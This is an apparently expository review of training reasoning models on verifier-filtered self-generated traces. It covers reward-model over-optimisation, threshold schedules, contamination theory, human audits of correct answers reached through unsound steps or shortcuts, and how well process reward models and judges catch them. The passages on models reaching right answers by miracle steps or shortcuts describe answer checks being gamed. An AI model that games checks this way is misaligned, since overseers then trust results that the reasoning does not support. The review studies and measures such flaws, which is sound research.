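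*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that scores every output too high by the same amount still ranks the outputs perfectly, so the error does not harm best-of-N selection. With a fixed threshold, however, adding 0.1 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.1, so more unsound traces pass the filter. Ranking is therefore safer than a fixed threshold when all traces share the same error, but it offers no protection against errors that raise some traces' scores more than others.

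Harmful errors are more likely at the extremes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the eventual fall to unusual responses, which appear when N is large. The reward model saw few such responses in training, and it may rely on features that only happened to correlate with quality there. Averaging several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The paper proposes a pessimistic correction that leaves the reward model unchanged.

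How far selection can usefully go depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a ceiling on the gain in true quality:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2\rho M)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among responses, $M$ is the number of human or model comparisons available for training the reward model, and $\rho$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the distribution of responses.

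For a threshold that keeps a share $q$ of the responses to each prompt, $D$ is $\log(1/q)$. A stricter threshold raises the ceiling only until $1/q$ reaches $1+2\rho M$. Beyond that point, selection pressure keeps growing but the reward model provides no more information. The ceiling rises slowly with the number of comparisons because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. Doubling the ceiling requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power.

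The theory makes a big simplification by treating the true qualities of different responses as independent draws from a bell curve, but its formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains in experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. The reward models scored general preferences, so the numbers do not transfer directly to verifiers of reasoning.

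Even with a perfect verifier, a strict threshold can leave too little to learn from. *R3S* (2026) gives a small example from multilingual reasoning, although its threshold selects problems for reinforcement learning, not traces for imitation. A problem enters translation training only if the model solves its English version often enough. With Qwen3-1.7B, the main score was 44.1% with no filter, 46.6% at a threshold of 1/6, 47.4% at 1/3 and 45.3% at 1/2. The paper attributes the drop at 1/2 to the loss of training problems, since the rewards kept getting cleaner as the threshold rose.

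### Should the threshold rise or fall during training?

ReST raises the threshold during training, while B-STaR lowers it. In ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues scale rewards to between 0 and 1 and choose increasing cut-offs from 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. The first non-zero cut-off must be above the current model's average reward. Higher cut-offs leave small datasets that models quickly overfit, so they continue training from the previous model at a lower learning rate.

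The reward rose with each cut-off. On a German-to-English translation set, it went from 70.9 out of 100 with ordinary supervised training to 77.8 after one batch and four cut-offs. A second batch with three more cut-offs raised it to 83.1. Human raters preferred all the ReST models to the baseline, but their ranking of the models differed from the reward model's, and by their ratings it was best to stop after one batch. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that the reward model becomes less accurate as the translation model moves away from its starting point. That would be over-optimisation in an actual training loop, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of stricter cut-offs from that of further rounds.

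In *B-STaR*, Zeng and colleagues start with a strict threshold and then relax it. They mainly train Mistral-7B on its own traces for MATH, a set of competition problems. The latest model generates a fresh batch each round, so the share of sound candidates should rise as the model improves, and the filter can then be looser. Suppose the filter passes 90% of sound traces. To keep the training set 90% sound, it can pass at most 0.3% of unsound traces when 3% of candidates are sound, but up to 10% when half are.

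Their filter keeps a trace if $r>\tau$, where $r$ is the sum described earlier, one point for a matching answer plus the lowest step score $s$. Since $s$ runs from −1 to 1, the threshold works out as follows:

| Threshold τ | A trace with the right answer passes if | A trace with a wrong answer passes if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s is above 0 | never |
| 0 | s is above −1 | s is above 0 |
| −0.1 | always | s is above −0.1 |

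At the team's default threshold of 0, the filter therefore keeps wrong answers whose steps look good, which a plain answer check would reject. It rejects almost no right answers.

To choose the settings for each round, Zeng and colleagues try different thresholds and sampling temperatures (a higher temperature gives more varied traces) on 600 training problems. They pick the pair with the highest average *balance score*. For a problem with $n$ selected traces, of which $n'$ are correct and distinct, this is

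$$\min\!\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}.$$

The first factor increases with quantity up to a target $n^*$, which works out to six traces per problem in the mathematics runs. This cap stops easy problems from dominating. The second factor is the share of kept traces that are correct and distinct, where "correct" refers only to the final answer. Keeping just two traces, both correct, scores 0.33, while keeping all 64 when 16 are correct and distinct scores 0.25. Keeping 15, of which 12 are correct and distinct, would score 0.8.

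Over nine rounds, the best temperature rose from 0.5 to 1.1, with one dip. The best threshold was 0 in the first round and −0.1 in every later one. The team concludes that filtering should be strict while the model is weak and looser afterwards. A single change of 0.1 is weak evidence for that, and it is hard to reconcile with the published formula. Under that formula, a right answer never scores below 0, so lowering the threshold from just under 0 to −0.1 can only add wrong answers and cannot improve the balance score. Yet a finer search chose values as low as −0.15. Perhaps the software scaled the step scores differently from the description, or the differences were sampling noise.

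Zeng and colleagues adjusted the settings partly because the traces were losing variety. In runs with fixed settings, they measured the share of distinct equations among the correct traces. This share fell sharply over nine rounds when the filter checked only answers, but adding the step score largely prevented the fall. In their main comparison, repeated training with an answer check raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH from 17.0% to 23.0%. However, the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts dropped from 60.8% to 57.2%, which leaves fewer problems with correct traces for the filter to keep in the next round.

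The table below lists single-attempt accuracy. The rows after the first use the same kind of training loop, and the code results come from Llama-3-8B.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH | APPS (code) | ARC-Challenge (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions only | 36.6% | 17.0% | 9.3% | not run |
| Answer or unit-test check | 44.0% | 23.0% | 17.3% | 71.2% |
| Answer and step scores, fixed settings | 46.8% | 23.2% | not run | not run |
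| Same, adjusting only the threshold | 49.1% | 24.6% | not run | not run |
| Same, adjusting only the temperature | 53.1% | 25.0% | not run | not run |
| B-STaR | 53.8% | 27.8% | 19.6% | 73.0% |

Most of the gain on GSM8K came from adjusting the temperature. On code and science questions the verifier was pass-or-fail, so temperature was the only setting to adjust. The MATH test has 500 problems, so the 1.4-point gain from adjusting the threshold alone amounts to seven problems and could easily be due to chance. Adjusting both threshold and temperature gained 23 problems, which is less likely to be due to chance.

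Timing also seems to matter. Using the final settings (temperature 1.1, threshold −0.1) from the start gave 40.4% on GSM8K and 18.2% on MATH, worse than the defaults. B-STaR's advantage was smaller with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat the best alternative by 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH.

### How much contamination can training tolerate?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give a theoretical answer for a very simple kind of training data. A generator labels examples and gets a share $p$ of the labels wrong. A verifier passes correct labels at rate $\phi$ and wrong ones at rate $\psi$, and a new model trains on what passes. They define a breakdown point

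$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

The new model's accuracy, measured against the best possible classifier, is 100% if the generator's error rate is below $p_\star$ and 0% if it is above.

The condition $p<p_\star$ is equivalent to $(1-p)\phi>p\,\psi$, which means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones in the kept set. In the notation used earlier, $p$ is $1-\pi$, $\phi$ is $a$ and $\psi$ is $b$, so the condition is that the sound share exceeds one half. If the verifier passes 90% of correct labels and 5% of wrong ones, the breakdown point $p_\star$ is about 0.947. With this verifier, a pool with 50% correct labels leads to perfect accuracy and a pool with 3% leads to complete failure.

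The switch is this sharp because the theorem assumes two equally common classes, whose features form overlapping bell-shaped clouds (a Gaussian mixture), and a linear classifier trained on unlimited data. Random errors average out, so the result depends only on whether most labels are correct. With two classes, a wrong majority consistently favors the opposite answer, so accuracy falls to zero rather than to chance. Most reasoning problems have many possible wrong answers, which need not agree. The theorem's examples also contain no reasoning text, so it cannot describe traces that reach a right answer through wrong steps.

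With limited data the switch becomes gradual. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, a model trained on data from a perfect verifier did as well as one trained on true labels. With a weaker verifier, performance peaked at around 10,000 examples and fell as more were added. The best amount of filtered data can therefore depend on how good the verifier is.

Their experiment with matrices shows that practice can depart far from the majority rule. A small transformer learned to compute eigenvalues (numbers that characterise a matrix) from 200,000 examples and got 20.2% of answers within a 1% tolerance. The team used it to generate up to 10 million new examples, then filtered them with a verifier that passed every answer within tolerance and a chosen share of the others. A new model trained on the unfiltered examples did worse than the generator, but perfect filtering nearly doubled accuracy.

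The new model overtook the generator once $p_\star$ reached about 0.65. Feng and colleagues describe this value as close to the generator's error rate and a sign of the predicted switch, but an accuracy of 20.2% implies an error rate of about 0.8. At a breakdown point of 0.65, about two-thirds of the training answers would still have been outside the tolerance. The new model improved anyway, perhaps because many of those answers were near misses and still informative. A reasoning trace with one bad step may also be partly useful, but we can't tell from this experiment.

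In a second experiment, the team fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise news and compared verifiers for selecting among its summaries. When Llama-2 itself was the verifier, keeping the summaries it scored as most predictable produced a better summariser than the original. A fine-tuned Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it as the verifier worked about as well as choosing at random. A model's skill at a task is therefore an unreliable guide to its false-pass rate when it verifies another model's output.

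### What later theory adds

Feng and colleagues analyse a single round with a verifier with fixed pass rates. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, vary the threshold. Their model is a linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. A model estimated from real data answers new questions with added noise, and a perfect verifier accepts any answer within $\delta$ of the truth. The model then retrains on the accepted answers.

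Even with this perfect verifier, a tighter threshold can make the model worse when retraining updates only some of the weights and freezes the rest, as many fine-tuning methods do to save compute. Errors in the frozen weights act like noise that no threshold can remove, and a smaller set of accepted answers averages out less of it. As the threshold tightens, prediction error first falls and then rises. This problem disappears when retraining updates all the weights, because the accuracy of the accepted answers improves faster than their number shrinks.

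Sheen and Zhou also find that some randomness in the generated answers helps, which fits B-STaR's rising temperature. If the model's existing errors are large compared with the added noise, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already answers well, so the model can learn little from them, however accurate they are. Noise occasionally produces an answer better than the model's usual one, and the filter can select it.

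Other work studies many rounds of filtering and training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) also uses linear regression but allows the verifier to be biased, so that it filters using partly incorrect information. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) study a verifier that is based on only a narrow part of the real data and keeps the outputs closest to its target output. In their Gaussian model, the average output moves to that target and variety shrinks towards zero, even when training retains all the earlier data. Stricter selection speeds up both changes. The result assumes that the target never changes, and a correct answer key allows more varied solutions than a single target output does.

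*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a related pattern in language models trained on mathematical reasoning. When every round used the same amount of reward-filtered data, performance improved at first and then declined. When the amount increased each round, performance rose more smoothly and mostly kept rising, though it still declined somewhat after very long training. A threshold that works in the first round may therefore require more rollouts in later rounds, even if the yield stays the same.

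## How often does a correct answer hide unsound reasoning?

Of the ways in which unsound reasoning can pass an answer check, guessing is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model attempts multiple-choice questions with four options. In 5% of attempts it reasons soundly and always gets the right answer. In the other 95% it picks an option at random and writes some reasoning to go with it. The check passes every sound trace and a quarter of the guesses, so the sound share of the kept traces is

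$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.25}=\frac{0.05}{0.2875}\approx 17\%.$$

The filter keeps 29% of rollouts, but 83% of those reached the correct answer by guessing. If the model can rule out two options before it guesses, the share with sound reasoning falls from 17% to about 10%.

Random guessing hardly matters when answers are open-ended. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A random guess is right one time in a thousand, so the same model would produce a training set that was 98% sound. However, people who have checked open-ended solutions by hand have found far more unsound reasoning than guessing could explain, so developers can't solve the problem just by avoiding multiple-choice questions.

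### What hand checks found

For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics read solutions by 12 open models from the Qwen and Llama families and marked the earliest wrong step in each or declared it free of errors. The sample contained equal numbers of right and wrong final answers, 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for three harder sets. Among the solutions with right answers, the share with a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Filtering by final answer alone would leave these shares of flawed solutions in the filtered data. No model did much worse than the others, and every model did worse on the harder sets.

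The team kept a solution only if at least three of up to five experts agreed on the verdict, and discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement. Experts agreed less often on flawed solutions, where they had to pick the same step, so the discards probably made the rates too low. However, the rates may overstate how many traces are unfit for training, because the experts also counted missing justifications as errors, and a trace with a small gap may still be good training data.

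*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a second set of human labels. Annotators checked 859 solutions with correct answers from two versions of Qwen3-4B-Base, one trained by reinforcement learning on answers alone and the other on a score for its reasoning. They judged 304 of the solutions (35%) unsound. The last column below shows their labels split by benchmark.

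| Problem set | Contamination, Zheng and colleagues | Contamination, Mang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | not checked |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 14% |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | not checked | 41% |
| AMC 2023 (competition) | not checked | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 53% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | not checked |

Drawing more samples doesn't remove the problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled up to 256 solutions per problem from Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models, used a reward model to choose among them, and had people check the reasoning. Their annotators ignored slips that did not affect the answer, a narrower definition of error than the one in *ProcessBench*. Accuracy by answer matching stayed above hand-checked accuracy at every sample count. Correct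 answers with unsound reasoning were considerably more common when they counted a problem as solved if any of its samples reached the right answer, which is also how a filter decides whether a problem enters the training set.

Contamination depended on a model's writing style as well as its capability. On AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower rate than Llama-3.1-70B, mainly because the larger model made more logical errors and skipped more steps. In one trace, Llama-3.1-70B outlines an approach under seven headings, calculates nothing, and then gives the correct answer, 245. Such a trace contains no false statement, so a verifier that looks only for wrong steps could pass it. Wang and colleagues warn that models trained on answer-filtered traces may mostly learn answers instead of methods, but they trained no models to test this.

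### How does wrong reasoning reach the right answer?

Mang and colleagues sorted the flawed solutions of their answer-trained model into six types. The sample had four attempts at each of 170 problems from four benchmarks.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero; the solution is x = 2, so no harm results | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets 1/4 | 22 |
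| Inductive overgeneralization | Checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct x = 73 in the next line | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case with the largest area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

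Trace D in the pencil problem belongs to the last type, which includes errors that cancel out. Some of these flaws would probably do more damage in training than others. A solution that forgets to check for zero may otherwise be worth imitating, but a miracle step leaves out the reasoning exactly where the problem required it.

To find out where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. By comparison, 64 different random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the correct answer only about 6% of the time. The model therefore often has access to the answer before it reasons, and can jump to it even if its derivation goes wrong.

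Mang and colleagues argue that neither easy problems nor lucky guesses nor rough estimation accounts for the whole result. The problems come from competitions, many of the answers are expressions or sets of numbers, and the model's candidate answers vary widely from problem to problem. They think memorization during pretraining probably contributes, though they describe the link as correlational. The test can't distinguish a memorized answer from one that the model worked out internally without writing the steps. If the test covered only the 21 miracle steps in the table, the gap between 83% and 63% amounts to about four cases.

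### Do stronger models still do this?

Mang and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 one attempt at each of 32 questions. They chose questions that their own small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude 4 Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The selection favoured questions with a tempting wrong route to the right answer, so these models' rates would probably be lower on ordinary problems. The annotators sometimes struggled to judge o4-mini's reasoning because it was so brief.

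*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) had people judge proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on problems with a final answer. When a correct answer also needed a valid proof to count, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 traces with correct answers (6.6%) had very low reasoning scores. Those scores depend largely on how many steps of a standard solution a trace covers, so an unusual but valid method might also score badly.

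*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) is the most directly relevant study of 2026 models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists annotated about three-quarters of the 237 traces, two language models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 154 traces with a correct answer, 24 contained a false step, a contamination rate of 16%. The other 83 traces had wrong answers and wrong reasoning, so an answer check would pass 24 of the 107 unsound traces, a false-pass rate of 22%.

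Most of the 24 errors did not affect the argument. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were errors in numbers or algebra that did not affect the answer. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, the model had to say whether fitting a mute raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency of a violin. It argued that an amplitude falls, and answered "down". The frequency does fall, but for another reason. Contamination is therefore 16% if every trace with a false step counts, and 1.3% if only traces without a valid argument count. Both figures are uncertain, because the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24 traces.

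Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, report higher figures for a related fault. They looked for shortcuts, such as guessing a formula or searching for an answer instead of deriving it, in 3,528 solutions by 11 models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. For each model, a panel of three language models classified between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of correct answers as shortcuts. GPT-4.1 was a deliberately weak comparison, and the other ten models were below 29%. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the rate was 2.2% on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

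Some of these shortcuts are sound. In one example, the task is to write a 32-digit number as a product of six consecutive primes. The model estimates their size, tests nearby numbers and finds six primes whose product matches. Ren and colleagues object that this search replaces the derivation the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer is correct. There is no obvious reason to filter this trace out of the training data, even if an examiner might mark it down.

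Ren and colleagues also treat their rates as lower bounds, because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged only 17% of clean solutions. But with those error rates, the panel undercounts shortcuts only when the true rate is above about 30%, and overcounts them when it is lower. Nearly all the rates for correct answers are below 30%, so some of them may be too high. The panel seems to raise fewer false alarms on easy problems, where it flagged only 2.2% of all solutions.

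The study also tested prompts that told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline problems they could not solve rigorously. With the strictest prompt, overall accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of attempts that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. The share of correct answers that relied on a shortcut therefore dropped from 16% to 6%. Declining a problem loses marks in an exam, but a filter for training data can discard the attempt. The same expert labels shaped both the prompt and the panel that judged the results, so the improvement may be smaller by an independent measure.

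### Do process checks solve the problem?

*ProcessBench* also measures how well process checks work. The verifier has to find the earliest error in a solution or pass it as error-free. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, collected results for many verifiers, including the following:

| Verifier | First error found, GSM8K | Sound solutions passed, GSM8K | First error found, Omni-MATH | Sound solutions passed, Omni-MATH |
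|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B (process reward model) | 32.4% | 91.7% | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (process reward model) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.1% |
| GenPRM-7B (process reward model that writes an analysis) | 61.4% | 92.7% | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| GPRM-14B (same, and sees later steps) | 62.3% | 93.4% | 72.5% | 78.3% |
| o1-mini (general reasoning model as judge) | 88.9% | 97.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% |

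The "sound solutions passed" columns are true-pass rates. The other columns only set an upper limit on the false-pass rate, because a verifier that flags the wrong step still rejects the trace. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini passes at most about 25% of unsound solutions.

Math-Shepherd's low scores probably result from how it was trained. Its developers labelled each step by how often continuing from it led to the right final answer. A wrong step that still tends to end in the right answer therefore gets a good label, so the model can miss the same errors that an answer check misses. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that process reward models score flawed reasoning too leniently when the answer is correct, and that developers make this worse when they tune such models only on how well they select correct answers.

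When Zhang and colleagues added later steps to the verifier's input, the share of cases in which it flagged the wrong step fell from 37.6% to 15.7%. Filters can use this method without generating any more steps, because the traces are already complete. Even so, GPRM-14B did worse on *ProcessBench* than o1-mini, a general model from 2024.

Other tests of recent models also show that errors are hard to locate. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that four small models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, identified the first error 58% to 66% of the time. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error only 65.8% of the time.

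All these scores may overstate how well a process check works after an answer check. About three-quarters of the flawed solutions in *ProcessBench* also have a wrong answer, so the answer check would already have removed them. The relevant measure is how well a verifier separates sound from unsound traces when both have the right answer.

Yeadon and colleagues tested how well eight language-model judges detect unsound reasoning. Without the reference answer, the judges flagged on average 52% of the 24 correct-answer traces that contained a false step, but also about 35% of the sound ones. Filtering correct-answer traces with a judge that had these average rates would reduce the share containing a false step only from 16% to about 12%, and would discard about a third of the sound traces. The judges varied widely. Over all traces, including those with wrong answers, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73%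 of the unsound ones and only 4% of the sound ones, while Qwen3-32B did little better than chance.

Giving the judges the correct answer raised detection by 30 percentage points on traces with wrong answers. On traces with a correct answer but a false step, detection fell from 52% to 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. Ling and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from supplying the answer.

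A wrong answer key does more damage. Yeadon and colleagues took traces with wrong answers and told the judges that those answers were correct. Detection fell 66 percentage points compared with the true key, to well below the rate with no key. Judges that had located the exact error now passed the trace 55% of the time. This can easily happen in practice, because 16 of the 99 questions the team examined closely had a wrong or physically defective reference answer. A filter that uses one faulty key for both the answer check and the judge could pass the same bad trace twice. Running the judge without the key avoids this double failure.

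A judge did much better in an easier setting. Mang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the reference answer and a description of the six types of flaw, then compared its verdicts with the human labels on the 859 solutions. It passed 9 of the 304 unsound solutions (3%) and 462 of the 555 sound ones (83%). Filtering with it would have reduced the share of unsound solutions from 35% to about 2%. The annotators could consult large language models, so their labels may not be fully independent of a model's judgement.

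The difference from the physics results probably has more to do with which judge checked which traces than with the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked a 4-billion-parameter model on problems that Gemini could mostly solve itself. The physics judges checked frontier models on questions those models often got wrong, and most of the errors the judges had to find were minor. Process checks are therefore most dependable when a strong model checks the work of a much weaker one. A laboratory training its best model on that model's own traces usually has no stronger judge available.

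### Rewarding the reasoning

Calling a large model for every trace is expensive, so Mang and colleagues used one to help train a smaller verifier. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each problem, and a 4-billion-parameter model learns to mark solutions against it. This rubric reward model detected unsound solutions better than an ordinary process reward model, with an F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) of 0.69 against 0.38. Of the solutions it scored zero, 98.2% were unsound, but so were 17.6% of those it gave full marks, so even the strictest threshold would let some unsound reasoning through.

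The team then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems using reinforcement learning with the rubric score as the reward, and compared it with the same model rewarded for correct answers. Their main measure, Verified Pass@1024, is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has both the right answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts. On AIME 2024, it was 26.7% with the answer reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward, or roughly 8 and 19 of the 30 problems. Both figures may be somewhat high, because even a judge with a 3% false-pass rate will sometimes accept a bad solution over so many attempts.

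In the human labels, the share of correct solutions with unsound reasoning changed less, from 38% (152 of 403) with the answer reward to 33% (153 of 457) with the rubric reward. The model produced more sound solutions, but about as many unsound ones as before. The mix of errors changed more. In a larger automated count, miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions were longer. That count excluded flawed solutions that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, so it covers only errors that the reward could have corrected.

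These gains come from reinforcement learning. Mang and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning on traces selected by rubric brings a similar improvement.

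## Does filtering make the trained model more accurate?

A fair test of a filter compares a model trained on traces that passed with one trained on the same number of traces chosen without the verifier. Few papers include this size-matched control, and their results conflict. When a stronger teacher wrote the traces, filtering changed accuracy by only a point or two, sometimes for the worse. Models trained on their own unfiltered traces ended up anywhere from half their starting score to 13 points above it.

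### Traces from a stronger model

In *Open Thoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to build a reasoning dataset, optimising one stage of the pipeline at a time. To test answer filters, they had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 solutions and, for each filter, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 that passed. One control used 31,600 solutions drawn at random, and another used all 63,200.

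When the training questions were mathematics, the model trained on the random half of the solutions averaged 41.6% (standard error 0.4) over eight tests of mathematics, code and science, while the model trained on solutions approved by a GPT model averaged 40.0% (standard error 0.5). The gap is about 2.5 times its own standard error, so filtering with this judge may have slightly lowered accuracy. However, the team compared several filters, which makes one gap of that size less surprising. Training on all 63,200 solutions gave 41.9%, so doubling the data barely helped.

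The best filter for code was a classifier trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's solutions from GPT-4o-mini's, and the best for science kept the longest answers. Neither checks correctness. No filter in any subject improved on the full set by enough to justify discarding data, so Guha and colleagues dropped the filtering stage. The choice of teacher model mattered much more. Replacing DeepSeek-R1 with QwQ-32B raised the average on the mathematics tests from 64.8% to 71.6%, although QwQ-32B is weaker on most benchmarks.

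Yu and colleagues ran a more extreme test in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They fine-tuned one copy of each student model only on the 22,222 traces from Qwen3-4B that passed the answer check, and another only on the 25,778 that failed it. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after training with the standard loss.

| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
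|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

The team repeated the comparison with a loss that puts less weight on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Across both losses, models trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on correct ones, and 94.7% of their gain. Training on correct traces gave higher accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, and the average advantage over all eight was 0.9 points. The published averages have no error bars, so it is hard to say whether that small advantage is real.

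The incorrect set is also 16% larger than the correct set, and it contains more attempts at hard problems, because those are the problems the teacher fails. Either difference could have helped the models trained on that set.

The result held in several variations. With Gemma3-12B as the teacher, both students tested scored no more than 0.6 points lower when trained on incorrect traces than when trained on correct ones. When the training questions covered science instead of mathematics, the gaps on the mathematics benchmarks were 0.4 and 0.9 points, and the models trained on incorrect traces did slightly better on other subjects.

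These numbers also help explain why Guha and colleagues found no benefit. Replacing every correct trace with an incorrect one lowered the score by about 0.9 points. If the harm is proportional to the share of incorrect traces in the training set, removing the incorrect traces that made up 54% of Yu and colleagues' original pool would raise the score by about half a point. That is about the size of the standard errors in *Open Thoughts*, so a similar experiment would probably not detect it.

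Adding incorrect traces helped less as the number of correct traces grew. Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 20.4% after training on 512 correct traces, and 26.4% when five incorrect traces were added for each correct one. The larger set had 3,072 traces, and because both runs made 15 passes through their data, the model also received six times as many updates. A developer with very few correct traces may do better to add the rejected ones than to train without them, but the comparison doesn't show that the rejected traces are as good as 2,560 more correct ones would have been.

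### What can a model learn from a wrong answer?

Yu and colleagues propose that students mainly learn ways of working from a teacher's traces, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a derivation going, and learn facts to a lesser extent. They call this the Behavioral Hypothesis. One of their examples asks for the product

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}.$$

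In both traces, the model simplifies each factor to $(k+1)/k$, writes out the product and cancels nearly every term. The correct trace starts at $k=1$ and gets 502, while the incorrect one starts at $k=2$ and gets 503/2. An answer check accepts only the first, but a model fine-tuned on either could learn almost the same method.

The team tested the hypothesis in four main ways. They first checked whether students had memorised the errors, by giving them the training problems again. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on these problems rose by 21.5 points, to 34.6%, after training only on wrong solutions, and by 23.3 points, to 36.4%, after training on correct ones. This rules out wholesale copying of wrong answers. But different wrong attempts at a problem often give different answers, so there may have been no single answer to memorise.

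Next, they trained larger students only on problems those students had already mastered. The students improved about as much as they did with 3,000 random problems, so they can't have gained mainly by learning answers to new problems. They could still have learned mathematical techniques from the teacher, since a student can solve a problem without knowing the best way to do it.

The third comparison varied the number of problems while keeping the total number of rollouts fixed. Accuracy was nearly the same with 500 problems as with 16,000, which suggests that covering many different facts matters little at this scale.

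The team also compared the models' internal activations on identical text and found that models trained on correct traces and models trained on incorrect traces resembled each other much more closely than either resembled the base model. After training, both versions of Qwen3-4B-Base also wrote answers of similar length, averaging about 1,495 tokens.

Together these tests are good evidence that the students were learning something other than answers. They are weaker evidence that unsound reasoning is harmless, because a trace with one wrong index is mostly sound. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a competent teacher wrote their incorrect traces and that many were nearly right. They limit their conclusion to local errors, excluding traces whose reasoning breaks down altogether.

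### Traces from the model itself

A model that trains on its own traces has no better model to imitate. By the averaging argument given earlier, a first update on unfiltered samples should change nothing on average, so any improvement should come from the filter. The experiments depart from this prediction in both directions.

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports the largest benefit from filtering. Its tasks are chains of up to five pull requests (proposed changes to a software project), and traces in the main dataset average 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls. GLM-4.6 does the tasks, then scores its own code by comparing it with the change the project's developers made. The filter keeps traces that score at least 0.8 out of 1. The team then fine-tuned GLM-4.6 once on 1,181 filtered samples and once on 1,181 unfiltered samples.

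| Test | Starting model | Trained without filter | Trained with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 60.8% | 9.0% | 61.8% |
| Toolathlon (using tools) | 15.7% | 0.0% | 14.4% |
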